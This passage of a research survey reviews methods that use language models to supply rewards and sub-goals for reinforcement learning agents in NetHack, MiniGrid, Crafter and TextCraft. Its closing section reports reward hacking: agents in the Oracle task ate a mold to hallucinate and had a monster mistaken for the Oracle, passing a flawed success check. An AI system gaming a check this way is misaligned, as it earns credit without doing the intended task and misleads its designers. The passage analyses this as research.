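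Results on the rarer rewards were more mixed. When the task was only to reach the second level, Motif learned faster than RND but ended with a lower success rate. On the third and fourth levels, Motif made substantial progress, while RND and the extrinsic reward alone stayed at zero. On the Oracle task, agents trained with both rewards succeeded in about 30% of episodes, but mostly by eating a monster that made them hallucinate the Oracle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also describes this exploit.

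The main result on the score task depends on a measure that researchers have since criticised. Matthews and colleagues point out that an agent can keep raising its score without leaving the first level, by killing weak monsters as they appear, so a higher score is only partial evidence of better play. The staircase results are more convincing because those agents had to go deeper.

Klissarov and colleagues also changed the agents' behaviour by changing the prompt. They started from a version without hints about how to play and added one of three instructions. With each instruction, they told Llama 2 to prefer one kind of behaviour and never to prefer the others.

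| Instruction | What they measured | Increase over the prompt without hints | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect gold | Gold collected | 106% | 64 to 157% |
| Go down the dungeon | Level reached | 17% | 9 to 26% |
| Fight monsters | Monsters killed | 150% | 140 to 161% |

This required writing only a sentence or two of instructions instead of a new reward function, though Llama 2 had to judge all the pairs again. The instructions sometimes had side effects. For example, the one about fighting raised the score of the confirmation message for attacking the player's pet, a little dog.

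### Messages from agents that already knew the score

Motif's agents could learn without the game's score, but its dataset came from agents trained on that score. Klissarov and colleagues trained ten such agents for a billion steps each and saved 100 episodes from each after every 100 million steps. The messages in these episodes describe fights, new levels and experience gains that an untrained agent would seldom see. Motif therefore benefited indirectly on the staircase and Oracle tasks from a frequent reward that the baseline agents did not receive.

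Motif tested how much the quality of this data mattered by removing all pairs that included a message from a high-scoring episode. Performance barely dropped even when only episodes with scores up to 700 were kept, which left about 100,000 pairs. It collapsed only when a few tens of thousands of pairs remained. Motif evidently doesn't need messages from skilled play. But the weaker episodes also came from agents trained with the score as a reward, so this experiment can't show whether Motif would work without that reward.

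Agents still did well on the score task when Llama 2 had to infer what good play was, but they did significantly better when the prompt included the one-sentence hint about monsters, gold and stairs. Some of the knowledge therefore came from the people who wrote the prompt, as with ELLM's sample goals.

### ONI: judging while the agent learns

Zheng and colleagues had judged the original ELLM impractical for NetHack. Their system, ONI, first appeared in 2024 and was published in 2025. It removes the need for Motif's dataset by training the agent and the reward together, using only messages the agent encounters.

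The main difficulty is speed. On one machine, 480 copies of the game produce about 32,000 steps per second, far more than a language model can read. If training waited for every judgement, it would slow to the speed of the language model. ONI avoids this by running the two *asynchronously*, so neither waits for the other:

1. The agent plays and learns as usual.
2. When it meets a message without a label, the system puts the message in a queue.
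3. A language model on a separate machine takes the newest message from the queue and labels it.
4. The label goes into a table, and the reward changes accordingly while the agent continues to play.

The language model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Over a run of 2 billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, it labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the observations. Training ran at roughly 80 to 95% of its original speed.

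ONI has three variants, which use the language model's answers in different ways:

| Variant | Question to the language model | Reward for a message |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Is this message helpful for making progress? | 1 if the table says it is helpful, otherwise 0 |
| Classification | The same | 1 if a trained network gives more than a 50% chance that it is helpful, otherwise 0 |
| Ranking | Which of these two messages is better? | A score from a reward model, as in Motif |

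If the language model has labelled "You kill the newt!" as helpful but has not yet labelled "You kill the jackal!", retrieval gives no reward for the second message. Classification probably does, because its network has learned from similar messages. Ranking can also give a larger reward for a rare treasure than for a few gold pieces. All three methods divide the reward by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, as Motif does.

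Classification matched Motif on the score task and both staircase tasks, and fell short only on the Oracle task. Zheng and colleagues also compared the two without extrinsic reward, measuring experience level, dungeon level, gold, and the number of places explored. Classification beat Motif on three of these four measures. ONI therefore largely overcomes the objection to Motif's dataset, because agents can make similar progress when every message comes from their own play, and without the extra billion steps that Motif needs for collecting data. However, the prompt contained Motif's hint about how to play, along with four sample messages that people had labelled.

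A coverage of 0.04% is still useful because the same messages appear repeatedly, and one label serves for every later appearance. Quadrupling the hardware for the language model produced many more labels without significantly improving performance. When the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, retrieval became much worse but classification did not, which shows the benefit of a network that can generalise.

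Ranking did not perform significantly better than classification, even though it can express how good an event is. Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents see too few kinds of messages this early in the game for the extra detail to matter.

Ranking also depended on which messages the language model compared. In one version, the pool contained each distinct message only once, so about 70,000 messages had an equal chance of selection, and the agent failed to learn. This was probably because very common messages, including the blank one, were rarely compared, which made their scores unreliable. An error in the blank message's score affects most of the agent's steps, so it matters far more than an error in a rare message's score.

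### A reward that only compares words

As a baseline, Zheng and colleagues adapted ELLM so that it needed no language model to judge messages or suggest goals. They gave it a single fixed goal, the same sentence about score, monsters, gold and stairs that appears in Motif's prompt. The method embeds a text as a *bag of words*, adding together a standard embedding for each word and ignoring word order. The reward for a message $m$ is its cosine similarity to the goal, as in ELLM but without the threshold, divided by $N(m)^3$ as in Motif. Using SentenceBERT instead would have made training about 20 times slower, even with stored embeddings.

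This simple reward came close to Motif and ONI on all the tasks and matched them on some. This is awkward for both methods because it suggests that tests on the early game require little of a large language model's knowledge. The goal sentence mentions killing monsters, so a message about killing a newt probably scores well just because it uses similar words.

The bag-of-words agents failed completely without the division by the number of appearances. Motif also failed without it, so this novelty term accounts for an important part of the results of both methods.

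Novelty isn't sufficient either. Klissarov and colleagues had tried rewarding every message equally, but this did not perform nearly as well as Motif. A fixed reward for any message had also failed in the work of Mu and colleagues. Agents seem to need some preference for relevant messages, but a crude one is enough in the early game.

The bag-of-words method can fail to distinguish opposite goals, as Zheng and colleagues demonstrated. One goal was essentially to collect gold but not kill monsters, and the other was to kill monsters but not collect gold. In this short form, the goals contain the same words, so a bag of words gives them the same embedding. The full sentences in the experiment differed somewhat more, but both mentioned gold, monsters and what to avoid. The two bag-of-words agents behaved almost identically, whereas with ONI one agent concentrated on gold and the other on combat.

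This test is the clearest evidence that the language model contributed something word matching could not. Its advantage came from following an instruction that contained "not", rather than from knowing how to play NetHack. People also helped by relabeling ONI's sample messages to suit each goal.

### Small and large judges

Klissarov and colleagues had found that larger versions of Llama 2 made better judges. They compared models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and agents reached the third level more often with larger models. The largest model also led to much more consistent success on the Oracle task.

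Zheng and colleagues did not see this difference when they ran Motif's own code with Llama 3.1. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions led to similar results on the score and Oracle tasks, so they used the smaller one for ONI.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Llama 3.1 came out a year after Llama 2, and its small version may already be good enough to rank a message about a hidden door above one about solid stone, in which case a larger model would do little better on these messages. With five runs per model, the comparison could also have missed a small difference.

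This is good news about cost for anyone building such a system. It is less encouraging for anyone who hoped, as Klissarov and colleagues did in 2023, that progress in language models would translate directly into better agents. Better models would produce better agents only in tasks where events are hard to judge, and messages from the first few levels of NetHack are usually easy to judge.

### MaestroMotif: one reward for each skill

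A single reward for "progress" is also less useful when a task has several different parts. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) divided the game into five skills and trained each with its own version of Motif's reward. The Discoverer explores a level and collects items, the Descender and Ascender look for stairs, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed.

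People chose the skills and described them in words, and language models did most of the rest:

1. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 compares pairs of observations separately for each skill. Messages alone did not give it enough context, so it also sees the character's level and experience, and how these have changed over the last 100 steps.
2. A reward model learns from each set of comparisons.
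3. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 writes code that determines when each skill can start and stop, and which one to practise next.
4. One network learns all five skills, with an input that indicates which skill is active.
5. When a user describes a new task, the larger model writes a short program that switches between the skills. The network needs no further training.

The table below covers four tasks. The Gnomish Mines are a side branch of the dungeon, Minetown is a settlement inside them, and Delphi is the Oracle's home. The two methods in the middle columns trained a separate agent for each task from its description, one using Motif's preferences and the other using the similarity between text embeddings. The agents in the last column received the task's own reward and the game score.

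| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Embedding similarity | Task reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Reach Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transactions with shopkeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

MaestroMotif also completed three longer tasks on which Motif and embedding similarity never succeeded. In one, the agent had to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there once it was hungry, and then return to the main dungeon and reach Delphi. It succeeded in 7.9% of attempts. A program can track such a sequence with a few variables, while a single network would have to discover all of it by trial and error.

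These tasks suit the method because the five skills closely match what the tasks require. An agent with a Merchant skill, for example, has a clear advantage in a test of trading. Part of the gain must come from how people chose to divide the game into skills, and the agent might be unable to do a task that needs a sixth.

The agent failed to learn most skills when it practised each one in separate episodes. When it alternated between skills within an episode, it first learned to explore and use stairs, and could then reach the shops and altars needed to practise the others.

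Larger models were clearly better at writing the programs, but not clearly better as judges in ONI. Writing a program that handles several conditions in the right order is harder than choosing between two messages, so a better model can help more.

### NetHack in 2026

Some of the strongest recent results in NetHack come from agents that use no language model. Matthews and colleagues, whose team includes two of the people behind Motif, return to rewards that researchers write by hand. Their agents learn from five of them:

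- seeing new parts of the map;
- going back up a level;
- wearing better armour;
- eating;
- gaining experience.

The first of these also replaces the game score as the measure of success. Since the map is finite, an agent eventually has to leave the first level to keep earning this reward.

Their method, Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces, combines the rewards in a new way, using weights that change during play instead of staying fixed. A *controller* chooses a weight for each of the five rewards and keeps these weights for between 1 and 128 steps. A second policy receives the weights and acts to earn the weighted sum. The agent can therefore prioritise food when it is hungry and the map when it isn't. Finding good fixed weights by hand would also have taken a lot of compute, because trying just three values for each of four rewards takes 81 combinations, and each combination needed five runs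 of more than 10 billion steps.

After 40 billion steps, these agents explored more than both agents with fixed weights and agents trained with an earlier method that follows one reward at a time. They often visited both the Gnomish Mines and the Oracle, while other agents tended to favour one branch. They also found the entrance to another branch, Sokoban, about twice as often as agents trained with the next best method. However, they learned more slowly than the others in the first few billion steps.

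The experiments did not include Motif or ONI. They also allowed more kinds of action than ONI's and ran for 20 times as many steps, so the results can't show whether hand-written rewards are better than a language model's. The two approaches could be combined, with a language model supplying some of the rewards that the controller weighs.

Language models that play NetHack themselves have also improved but remain far from winning. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a library of 78 skills written as code, such as exploring a level or picking up armour. With these skills, GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, reached the fourth level in 84% of games and the Gnomish Mines in 47%. Cupiał and colleagues conclude that such agents "do not come close to solving NetHack". GPT-5 was about a year old when the paper was published in September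 2026, so newer models may do better. In April 2026, Matthews and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, only humans had beaten the game.

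## 2023 to 2026: sub-goals for long tasks

ELLM's goals are independent of each other, so in Crafter the agent can eat a plant, chop a tree or attack a skeleton in any order. This suits pretraining, but once the agent has a task, many sensible goals become distractions, and the order of the useful ones matters. Researchers therefore use a language model to break the task into ordered sub-goals. In the two-room grid, the sub-goals would be to pick up the key, open the door and reach the goal square.

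The language model lists the steps as sub-goals, and a separate test detects when the agent has completed each one. Completing a sub-goal can earn the agent a bonus. The sub-goals can also form a *curriculum* (a series of training tasks that prepare the agent for the full one) or serve as instructions to a goal-conditioned policy.

Suppose each of the three steps takes one particular sequence of four actions, each chosen from ten possible actions. A random agent completes the whole task about once in $10^{12}$ attempts but gets the key about once in $10^4$. If a bonus teaches it to get the key reliably, it needs about $10^4$ more attempts to open the door, and another $10^4$ to reach the goal square.

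Sub-goals also help with *credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier actions led to a reward. If the only reward comes after 60 steps, the learning algorithm has to spread the credit over all 60, including any wrong turns. A reward for getting the key at step 20 shows that some of the first 20 steps were useful. CALM, a method from 2024, uses a language model to break tasks into sub-goals, but its evaluation measured only how accurate the sub-goals were, not whether they helped an agent learn.

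### A teacher that lists the steps

*Large Language Models for Structured Task Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and Del Ser, 2025) uses a language model to propose sub-goals in six MiniGrid tasks. Two involve crossing a series of rooms, two involve fetching a key to unlock a door and reach a ball, and two are mazes with obstacles. At the start of an episode, the language model receives the whole grid as a table of symbols and lists the objects to interact with and their coordinates. The agent sees only a window of 7 by 7 squares.

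The agent receives one sub-goal at a time, and a bonus for completing it:

$$r = r^e + \alpha\, r^g, \qquad r^g = 1 - \frac{t_g}{t_{\max}}$$

Here $t_g$ is the step at which the agent completes the sub-goal, $t_{\max}$ is the maximum length of an episode, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.2. If an episode can last 200 steps and the agent picks up the key at step 50, the bonus is $0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.15$. The agent gets the bonus for each sub-goal only once, so it can't increase its reward by repeatedly picking up the key.

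The researchers compared three ways of showing the agent its sub-goal:

- **Position.** Two numbers give the distance to the target along each axis.
- **Object.** Three numbers give its type, colour and state, for example a closed red door.
- **Text.** An embedding of 384 numbers represents a phrase such as "pick up the yellow key". A program lists the possible phrases in advance and replaces the language model's wording with the closest one.

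In the room-crossing tasks, where the next door was usually in or near the agent's view, sub-goals given as objects or text improved learning efficiency by 6 to 48% over positions. In the larger key task, agents given positions needed 40% fewer training steps than those given text, and 7% fewer than those given objects. A position shows the agent which way to go even when the key is out of sight and a description of it is little help.

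Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues then tested the bonus and the instruction separately, using the object form. Agents that saw their sub-goals but received no bonus failed on the four tasks with longer gaps between rewards. Agents given only the bonus still learned, so most of the benefit came from the bonus, although seeing the sub-goals as well made learning about 12 to 20% faster in two of the tasks. An agent trained on the bonus alone needs no language model after training, because its policy never takes a sub-goal as input.

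The headline result is that agents needed 90 to 99% fewer training steps than with AMIGo or L-AMIGo, the methods in which a teacher network learns to set goals. In several tasks, those two had not succeeded even after a billion steps. But this comparison greatly overstates the language model's contribution, because the model took no part in the training itself. Querying it in every episode would have been too slow, so the researchers used a substitute:

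1. They asked each language model for sub-goals on 1,000 levels of each task.
2. They compared the answers with those of an *oracle*, a source of correct sub-goals, to measure the model's error rate.
3. During training, they took the oracle's sub-goals for each new level and replaced some with wrong ones at that error rate.

The agents had a partly corrupted copy of the right answer for every level, while AMIGo and L-AMIGo had to discover useful goals themselves. Anyone with such an oracle could train an agent directly on its answers. The experiment is better evidence about how agents cope with imperfect sub-goals than about how much a language model reduces the training they need.

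### Letting the agent choose between plans

With only one list of sub-goals, the agent has no alternative if the language model makes a mistake. *LgTS* (Shukla, Gao and colleagues, 2024) asks the model for several plans and lets the agent find out which one works. Its version of DoorKey has two keys, a door, a goal square and lava, which ends the episode. The prompt to Llama 2 lists these objects and three conditions that the agent can detect: being at an object, holding an object, and an object being unlocked. It doesn't specify which conditions apply to which objects.

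In a sample answer, Llama 2 gives four plans:

- get key 1, unlock the door, reach the goal;
- get key 2, unlock the door, reach the goal;
- unlock the door, reach the goal;
- get key 2, reach the goal.

The last two leave out a necessary step. A program merges all four into a graph in which each point is a sub-goal and each arrow is a sub-task with its own policy. A simple teaching algorithm, which involves no language model, then decides what the agent practises:

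1. Start with the arrows that lead out of the starting point.
2. Choose one, usually the one with the highest estimated return, and train its policy for a short time.
3. Update the estimate $Q$ with the average return $g$ from that practice, using $Q \leftarrow \alpha g + (1-\alpha)Q$, where $\alpha$ sets how fast the estimate changes.
4. Once a policy succeeds reliably and has stopped improving, mark its arrow as learned. Add the arrows that lead onward, and drop any that could only lead to a point the agent can already reach.
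5. Repeat until the agent can reach the goal.

If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and a sub-task with an estimate of 0.2 returns 0.8, its new estimate is 0.26. The agent will then practise it more often than a sub-task that keeps returning zero, such as unlocking the door without a key. In the example, the agent settles on key 2, which is closer to the door. Llama 2's prompt contained no map, so the model could not have used distance to choose between the keys.

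Shukla and colleagues compared LgTS with the same algorithm using a correct graph from an oracle. They ran each test ten times:

| Task | Steps, Llama 2's graph | Success | Steps, correct graph | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 4.0 million | 92% | 2.7 million | 94% |
| With irrelevant objects added | 4.6 million | 84% | 3.2 million | 90% |
| With synonyms in the prompt | 4.9 million | 81% | 2.7 million | 94% |
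| Search and rescue | 11.3 million | 76% | 8.6 million | 87% |

The agent needed about 30 to 80% more training with Llama 2's graphs than with correct ones. The irrelevant objects were kitchen items such as an apple or a plate. Some plans included them, but others avoided them, so the agent could still succeed. The synonyms included "gate" for "door" and a less helpful one, "code" for "key". In the search-and-rescue task, the agent has to unlock a door, collect a fire extinguisher, put out a fire and rescue survivors.

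All the other baselines had success rates of 5% or less, mostly after 50 million steps. These included an agent that received shaped rewards based on the oracle's correct graph, so bad plans cannot explain the failures. That agent tended to go for key 1 and never learned to reach the door from there. LgTS seems to succeed largely because it learns a separate policy for each step, which would also help with sub-goals written by a person.

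The agent that learned from scratch never succeeded, but this is weaker evidence for LgTS than it seems, because Forbes and colleagues' agent learned a different DoorKey grid without any bonus once they had chosen a suitable discount factor. LgTS also relies on exact information about the grid and on a program that reports which conditions are true. The agent needs this program even after training, to determine when to switch from one policy to the next.

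### Hints inside a learned world model

DLLM, which did much better than ELLM in Minecraft, uses goals that fall between a set of independent goals and an ordered plan. The language model gives several goals without ranking them, but it gives new ones when it is queried again as the situation changes. In HomeGrid, where the agent has a household task, the model gives the agent one room to go to and one thing to do there.

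As *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* describes, the agent pursues these hints in imagined experience:

1. Every 10 steps, or every 20 in Minecraft, a GPT model receives a caption of the situation and suggests goals.
2. A *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, learns to predict both the next observation and a caption of the change.
3. From each stored situation, the agent imagines the next 15 steps.
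4. A program compares each imagined caption with the goals, and pays a reward the first time one matches closely enough.

The reward at imagined step $t$ is

$$r^{int}_t = \alpha \sum_k w_{k,t}\, i_k$$

where $w_{k,t}$ is the similarity between the caption and goal $k$, counted only on the first match above 0.5. The factor $i_k$ is the RND term that makes familiar goals pay less. Because the agent trains on imagined steps, it can practise reaching a goal many times from one real situation.

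In Crafter, the researchers changed one part of the method at a time and trained each version for a million steps:

| Version | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Full method with GPT-4 | 26.4% |
| Intrinsic reward half as large | 23.9% |
| Intrinsic reward twice as large | 20.3% |
| Goals suggested without information about the agent | 19.2% |
| Repeated rewards for the same goal within an imagined sequence | 17.1% |
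| Reward does not fade with familiarity | 14.3% |
| Dynalang, which reads the goals but earns nothing for them | 16.4% |

Without the fading, the hints did not help, much as Motif had failed without its penalty for repetition. Goals that ignored the agent's situation still seemed to help a little, probably because GPT-4 knew what is generally worth doing in such a game, but most of the gain came from matching the goals to the situation.

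In HomeGrid, the researchers varied how much information they gave GPT-4. When the prompt covered only the agent's own view, 53% of GPT-4's goals were correct. This rose to 62% when the prompt included the location and state of relevant objects, and to 67% when it covered all objects. The agent's performance improved too. With full information, the agent did about as well as one whose goals were always correct, even though a third of its goals were wrong.

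DLLM's reported gains over the strongest competing method were 41.8% in HomeGrid, 21.1% in Crafter and 9.9% in Minecraft. Although the Minecraft gain is the smallest, it is one of the more convincing because the competitor was DreamerV3, on which DLLM builds. Waiting for GPT-4 took up 7.5 of the 16.5 days of training.

### One consultation before training

SCOPE avoids this wait by using the language model only at the beginning. Its test environment is TextCraft, a text-only game based on Minecraft's crafting recipes. The agent must collect materials and craft items in the right order, and receives a reward only for the final item.

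The language model reads 50 demonstrations and writes two short programs. One splits any demonstration into sub-goals, and the other checks whether the agent has reached a given sub-goal. The method then trains two small networks:

- The *employee* chooses individual actions to reach the current sub-goal.
- The *manager* chooses the next sub-goal.

Both first learn to imitate the demonstrations, then improve through reinforcement learning in a simulated version of the game. Shorter successful attempts count for more.

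The program's sub-goals are usable but odd. In one demonstration, the player collects two logs, turns them into eight planks and uses six of the planks to make trapdoors. The program's sub-goals are one log, six planks and one trapdoor. One log makes only four planks, so an agent that stops at one log must go back for another before it can make six planks. A hand-written rule that set a sub-goal after each crafted item avoided such problems but raised the success rate only from 56% to 58%.

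*SCOPE* compares its method mainly with ADaPT, an agent that uses a language model to plan while it plays. SCOPE succeeded in 56% of games and took an average of 3.0 seconds, while ADaPT with GPT-3.5 succeeded in 52% and took 164.4 seconds. SCOPE was much faster, but its small lead in success depends on ADaPT using an old model. With GPT-4o, which is itself from 2024, ADaPT reached 58%.

The two methods are also hard to compare directly because ADaPT used an off-the-shelf language model, while SCOPE learned from nearly 500,000 demonstrations. A program generated these by solving the recipes and adding 10% random actions. SCOPE's simulator also tracked the exact contents of the agent's inventory. A fairer comparison is with an agent that had the same network design and training as SCOPE's employee but no sub-goals. That agent succeeded in 28% of games, so sub-goals and the manager together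 doubled the success rate.

Much of this depends on the manager, which learned to choose sub-goals that the employee could reach. When the employee instead followed a fixed list of achievable sub-goals, success fell to 24%, because one failed step could ruin the rest of the plan. Small error rates compound over a long sequence. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the agent completes all five in 59% of attempts, and at 95% per step it completes them in 77%.

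### Keeping the advice in memory

An agent that consults a language model only once cannot ask it for help later. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) allows occasional queries and stores useful answers in a *memory graph*. The graph links the final goal to its sub-goals, and each sub-goal to short sequences of observations and actions that may achieve it. Some of these sequences come from the language model before training, and others from the agent's own successes.

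The agent queries the language model again only when the graph has been almost no help for several episodes in a row. A filter then discards low-confidence answers, measuring confidence by either the probabilities of the model's words or the agreement between repeated answers. The filter cannot detect errors that the model makes confidently and consistently. As a second safeguard, the agent's own sequences replace stored ones when they achieve a higher return, and entries that go unused for long enough are removed from the graph.

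For each step, a program calculates how closely the agent's behaviour matches the stored advice:

$$U = c \cdot \hat r \cdot \rho \cdot \text{similarity}$$

Here $c$ is the confidence in the stored entry, $\hat r$ is its estimated reward, and $\rho$ measures how much the entry's sub-goal overlaps with the agent's current one. Picking up a key and picking up a ball involve three distinct elements (the action, the key and the ball) and share only the action, so $\rho$ would be 1/3.

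MIRA doesn't add $U$ to the reward. It adds it to the *advantage*, the learning algorithm's estimate of how much better an action is than the average action in the same situation:

$$\tilde A = \eta A + \xi U$$

Early in training, the agent has rarely received a reward, so $A$ is close to zero or mostly noise. If $A = 0$, $U = 0.4$ and $\xi = 0.5$, the action gets a value of 0.2, so it still counts as slightly good. During training, $\xi$ shrinks to zero and $\eta$ rises to one, so the final policy depends only on the real reward and the trained agent no longer needs the language model. The weight in IGE-LLMs shrinks in a similar way.

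Nourzad and Joe-Wong report that MIRA performed as well as methods that rely on frequent advice, while making far fewer queries. It may lose some of this advantage in unfamiliar levels, because it selects stored sequences by the level's layout, and advice about one maze may not help much in another.

### Learning from recorded attempts

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts and cannot explore. Sub-goals are still useful here, because they show which parts of a recording made progress. Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, ask a language model for an ordered list of $K$ sub-goals and a function that assigns every state to a stage $k$, from 1 to $K$. They then add a reward based on a potential that depends on both the stage and the time:

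$$\Phi(s_t,t) = -\frac{t}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{k_t}, \qquad r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1) - \Phi(s_t,t)$$

For example, with a maximum length of $T = 100$ and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent in stage 1 at step 50 has a potential of −0.5. If the next action leaves the agent in stage 1, the added reward is $-0.99 \times 0.51 + 0.5 \approx -0.005$. If it takes the agent to stage 2, the added reward is $-0.99 \times 0.255 + 0.5 \approx 0.248$. Falling back to stage 1 would then bring a penalty of about the same size.

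As with other potentials, the terms in between cancel. A successful attempt of $N$ steps receives a total of

$$-\gamma^N\,\frac{N}{TK}$$

This sum doesn't depend on which stages the agent passed through along the way, so two successful attempts of equal length receive the same total. But the sum is not zero, and an attempt that ends in an earlier stage loses more. The best policy is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if the potential is set to zero at the end.

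Gu and colleagues report better results than earlier offline methods on four navigation tasks, and competitive results when the order of the sub-goals was partly wrong. Navigation suits the method because an agent's position in a maze usually shows how far it has got. The method assumes that every successful attempt passes through the same stages in the same order, which would be false in the grid with two keys if the list of sub-goals named only one key.

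### How the methods differ

| Method | When it queries the language model | What the model provides | What checks progress | Language model needed after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid teacher | On 1,000 sample levels per task | Ordered list of objects and positions | Exact state of the grid | Only if the policy takes sub-goals as input |
| LgTS | Before training | Several plans, merged into a graph | A program that detects conditions | No |
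| DLLM | Every 10 or 20 steps | Two or five goals | Predicted captions and text similarity | No |
| SCOPE | Once, before training | Two programs, which split demonstrations and test sub-goals | One of those programs | No |
| MIRA | Before training, and when its memory stops helping | Sub-goals, example sequences and action preferences | Similarity to stored sequences | No |
| STO-RL | Before training | Ordered list and a function that assigns stages | The function | No |

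Most of these methods use the language model to write a plan or a program in advance, so the computation it requires no longer grows with the length of training. But a mistake in the plan or program can affect every episode that follows.

### When a step is wrong

A wrong sub-goal does more harm when the agent can't skip it. An ELLM agent loses little from an impossible goal, because it can pursue the others on the list. The MiniGrid teacher, however, moves to the next sub-goal only after the agent completes the current one. If the current sub-goal is to reach a point inside a wall, the agent can earn no more bonuses in that episode.

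Language models made many such mistakes when a task depended on the layout. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 got 97% of the positions right in the smaller key task but 54% in the four-room task, where it had to identify the next door. It produced a completely correct plan for only 179 of the 1,000 four-room levels. Agents still learned the four-room task, perhaps because nearly all its sub-goals are doors, so the agent learns to open doors even from a wrong one.

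None of Llama's 1,000 plans for the harder maze was completely correct, and a large bonus made the errors more harmful. In the key tasks, where the plans were mostly right, a larger bonus could speed up learning. The weight of 0.2 is a compromise between these two effects.

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether agents that see their sub-goals can cope with a real language model after training. Some agents had trained on perfect sub-goals, and others on sub-goals with errors added at the model's measured rate:

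| Sub-goal shown as | Llama: trained on perfect sub-goals | Llama: trained with errors | DeepSeek: trained on perfect sub-goals | DeepSeek: trained with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 72.8% | 97.9% | 55.2% | 99.8% |
| Object | 63.0% | 89.6% | 73.9% | 91.9% |
| Text | 63.0% | 78.2% | 72.1% | 85.5% |

Agents trained on perfect sub-goals relied on them too much, while agents trained on sub-goals with added errors had presumably learned when to ignore them. This is also the best evidence that the added errors were a reasonable substitute for a language model's real errors, although a real model may repeat the same mistake in similar levels.

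Wrong sub-goals can help agents learn. In the larger key task, with sub-goals shown as objects or text, agents learned fastest with DeepSeek's error rate, although DeepSeek identified only 76% of the objects correctly, compared with 93% for Llama. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the wrong objects were often closer to the agent, so it learned sooner that following sub-goals is rewarded. A follow-up test that first trained agents for a million steps on nearby sub-goals supported this explanation.

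SCOPE shows most clearly that wrong sub-goals can harm an agent. The researchers replaced some of the item names in its sub-goals with others, using the same replacements throughout training and testing. With 25% of the names replaced, success fell from 56% to 9%, far below the 28% achieved by the agent without sub-goals. With all of them replaced, it fell to 2%. Because the replacements were consistent, the agent never saw a correct version to learn from, as it would have with random errors. SCOPE's employee also pursues only the sub-goal it receives, so it spends its time collecting the wrong things.

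### When a step is missing or undetectable

A missing step usually does less damage than a wrong one, because it only leaves a longer gap. If the plan for the grid omits the key, the agent has to find the key and open the door before its first bonus. In the earlier example, this would take about $10^8$ random attempts instead of $10^4$ for each step, still far fewer than $10^{12}$. Vague sub-goals also help somewhat. Removing quantities from SCOPE's sub-goals, so that one plank counted as much as six, lowered the success rate, but it remained higher than without any sub-goals.

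Shukla and colleagues found that language models are more likely to omit or confuse steps when they don't know what the objects are for. When debris that the agent had to move was added to the search-and-rescue task, Llama 2 also applied "moving" to other objects, such as the door and the fire extinguisher. Its graph needed 7.3 changes on average to match the correct one. Switching to GPT-4 reduced this to 5.1, while keeping Llama 2 but telling it which conditions applied to which objects reduced it to 4.6.

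A correct step that the test cannot detect is no more useful than a missing one, and can be worse if the agent must complete it before receiving the next. Most of these experiments avoid the problem because the simulator can provide the agent's exact position or what it is carrying. DLLM comes closest to doing without this information, as it uses a trained captioner to describe each change. But the captioner's training labels came from a modified simulator, and its input included the agent's inventory and nearby objects.

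SKILL-LR, from November 2026, also uses language models to track the plan. One model identifies the active sub-goal, and another writes the reward for it. If the first model misidentifies the stage the agent has reached, even a perfectly written reward will encourage the wrong step.

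## 2023 to 2026: wrong rewards and exploited rewards

A reinforcement learning agent learns to repeat whatever earns a reward, so it may earn a high reward in a way the designer did not intend, which is called *reward hacking*. A language model that supplies rewards can cause this by rewarding the wrong thing, or by teaching the agent skills that let it exploit a flaw in the task's own reward.

### The hallucinated Oracle

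Motif ran into a flaw of this kind in NetHack's Oracle task. Its agents, trained on both rewards, reached a success rate of about 30%, but Klissarov and colleagues found that they almost never went past the first level, although the Oracle lives much deeper. They had learned a different routine:

1. Survive, for thousands of turns if necessary, until a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
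3. Find another monster and avoid attacking it, even if it attacks first.
4. Stay alive until the hallucination makes this monster look like the Oracle.

The environment counts the task as complete when a character near the agent appears to be the Oracle, so the agent received the full reward.

The agents were exploiting the environment's reward, not the intrinsic reward from Llama 2. The intrinsic reward encouraged them to fight well and stay alive, and without those skills they could hardly have waited so long for the right monster. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward alone never found this exploit.

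Klissarov and colleagues use the term *misalignment by composition* for cases like this, where two rewards that are harmless on their own produce bad behaviour together. The term somewhat understates the role of the extrinsic reward, which was harmless on its own only because agents trained on it alone made no progress. The success check was already flawed, and another method that explored well enough might also have found the flaw.

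Rewording the prompt with almost no change in meaning removed the behaviour, and the agents instead learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. It would be hard to tell from reading the two prompts which one would lead to cheating, so nobody could apply this remedy in advance. On the score task, the same rewording made no significant difference.

Fixing the success check is more reliable. When the task counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating, Motif still performed well, though its success rate was lower.

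### False rewards and missed rewards

In other systems, the model's own reward is wrong. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* examined rewards from vision-language models that measure how similar an instruction is to what the agent has done. It tested two such methods, Pixl2R and ELLM−. Pixl2R compares the instruction with only the current image. ELLM−, a variant of ELLM, compares it with changes in what the agent sees, and uses instructions written by experts instead of a language model's suggestions.

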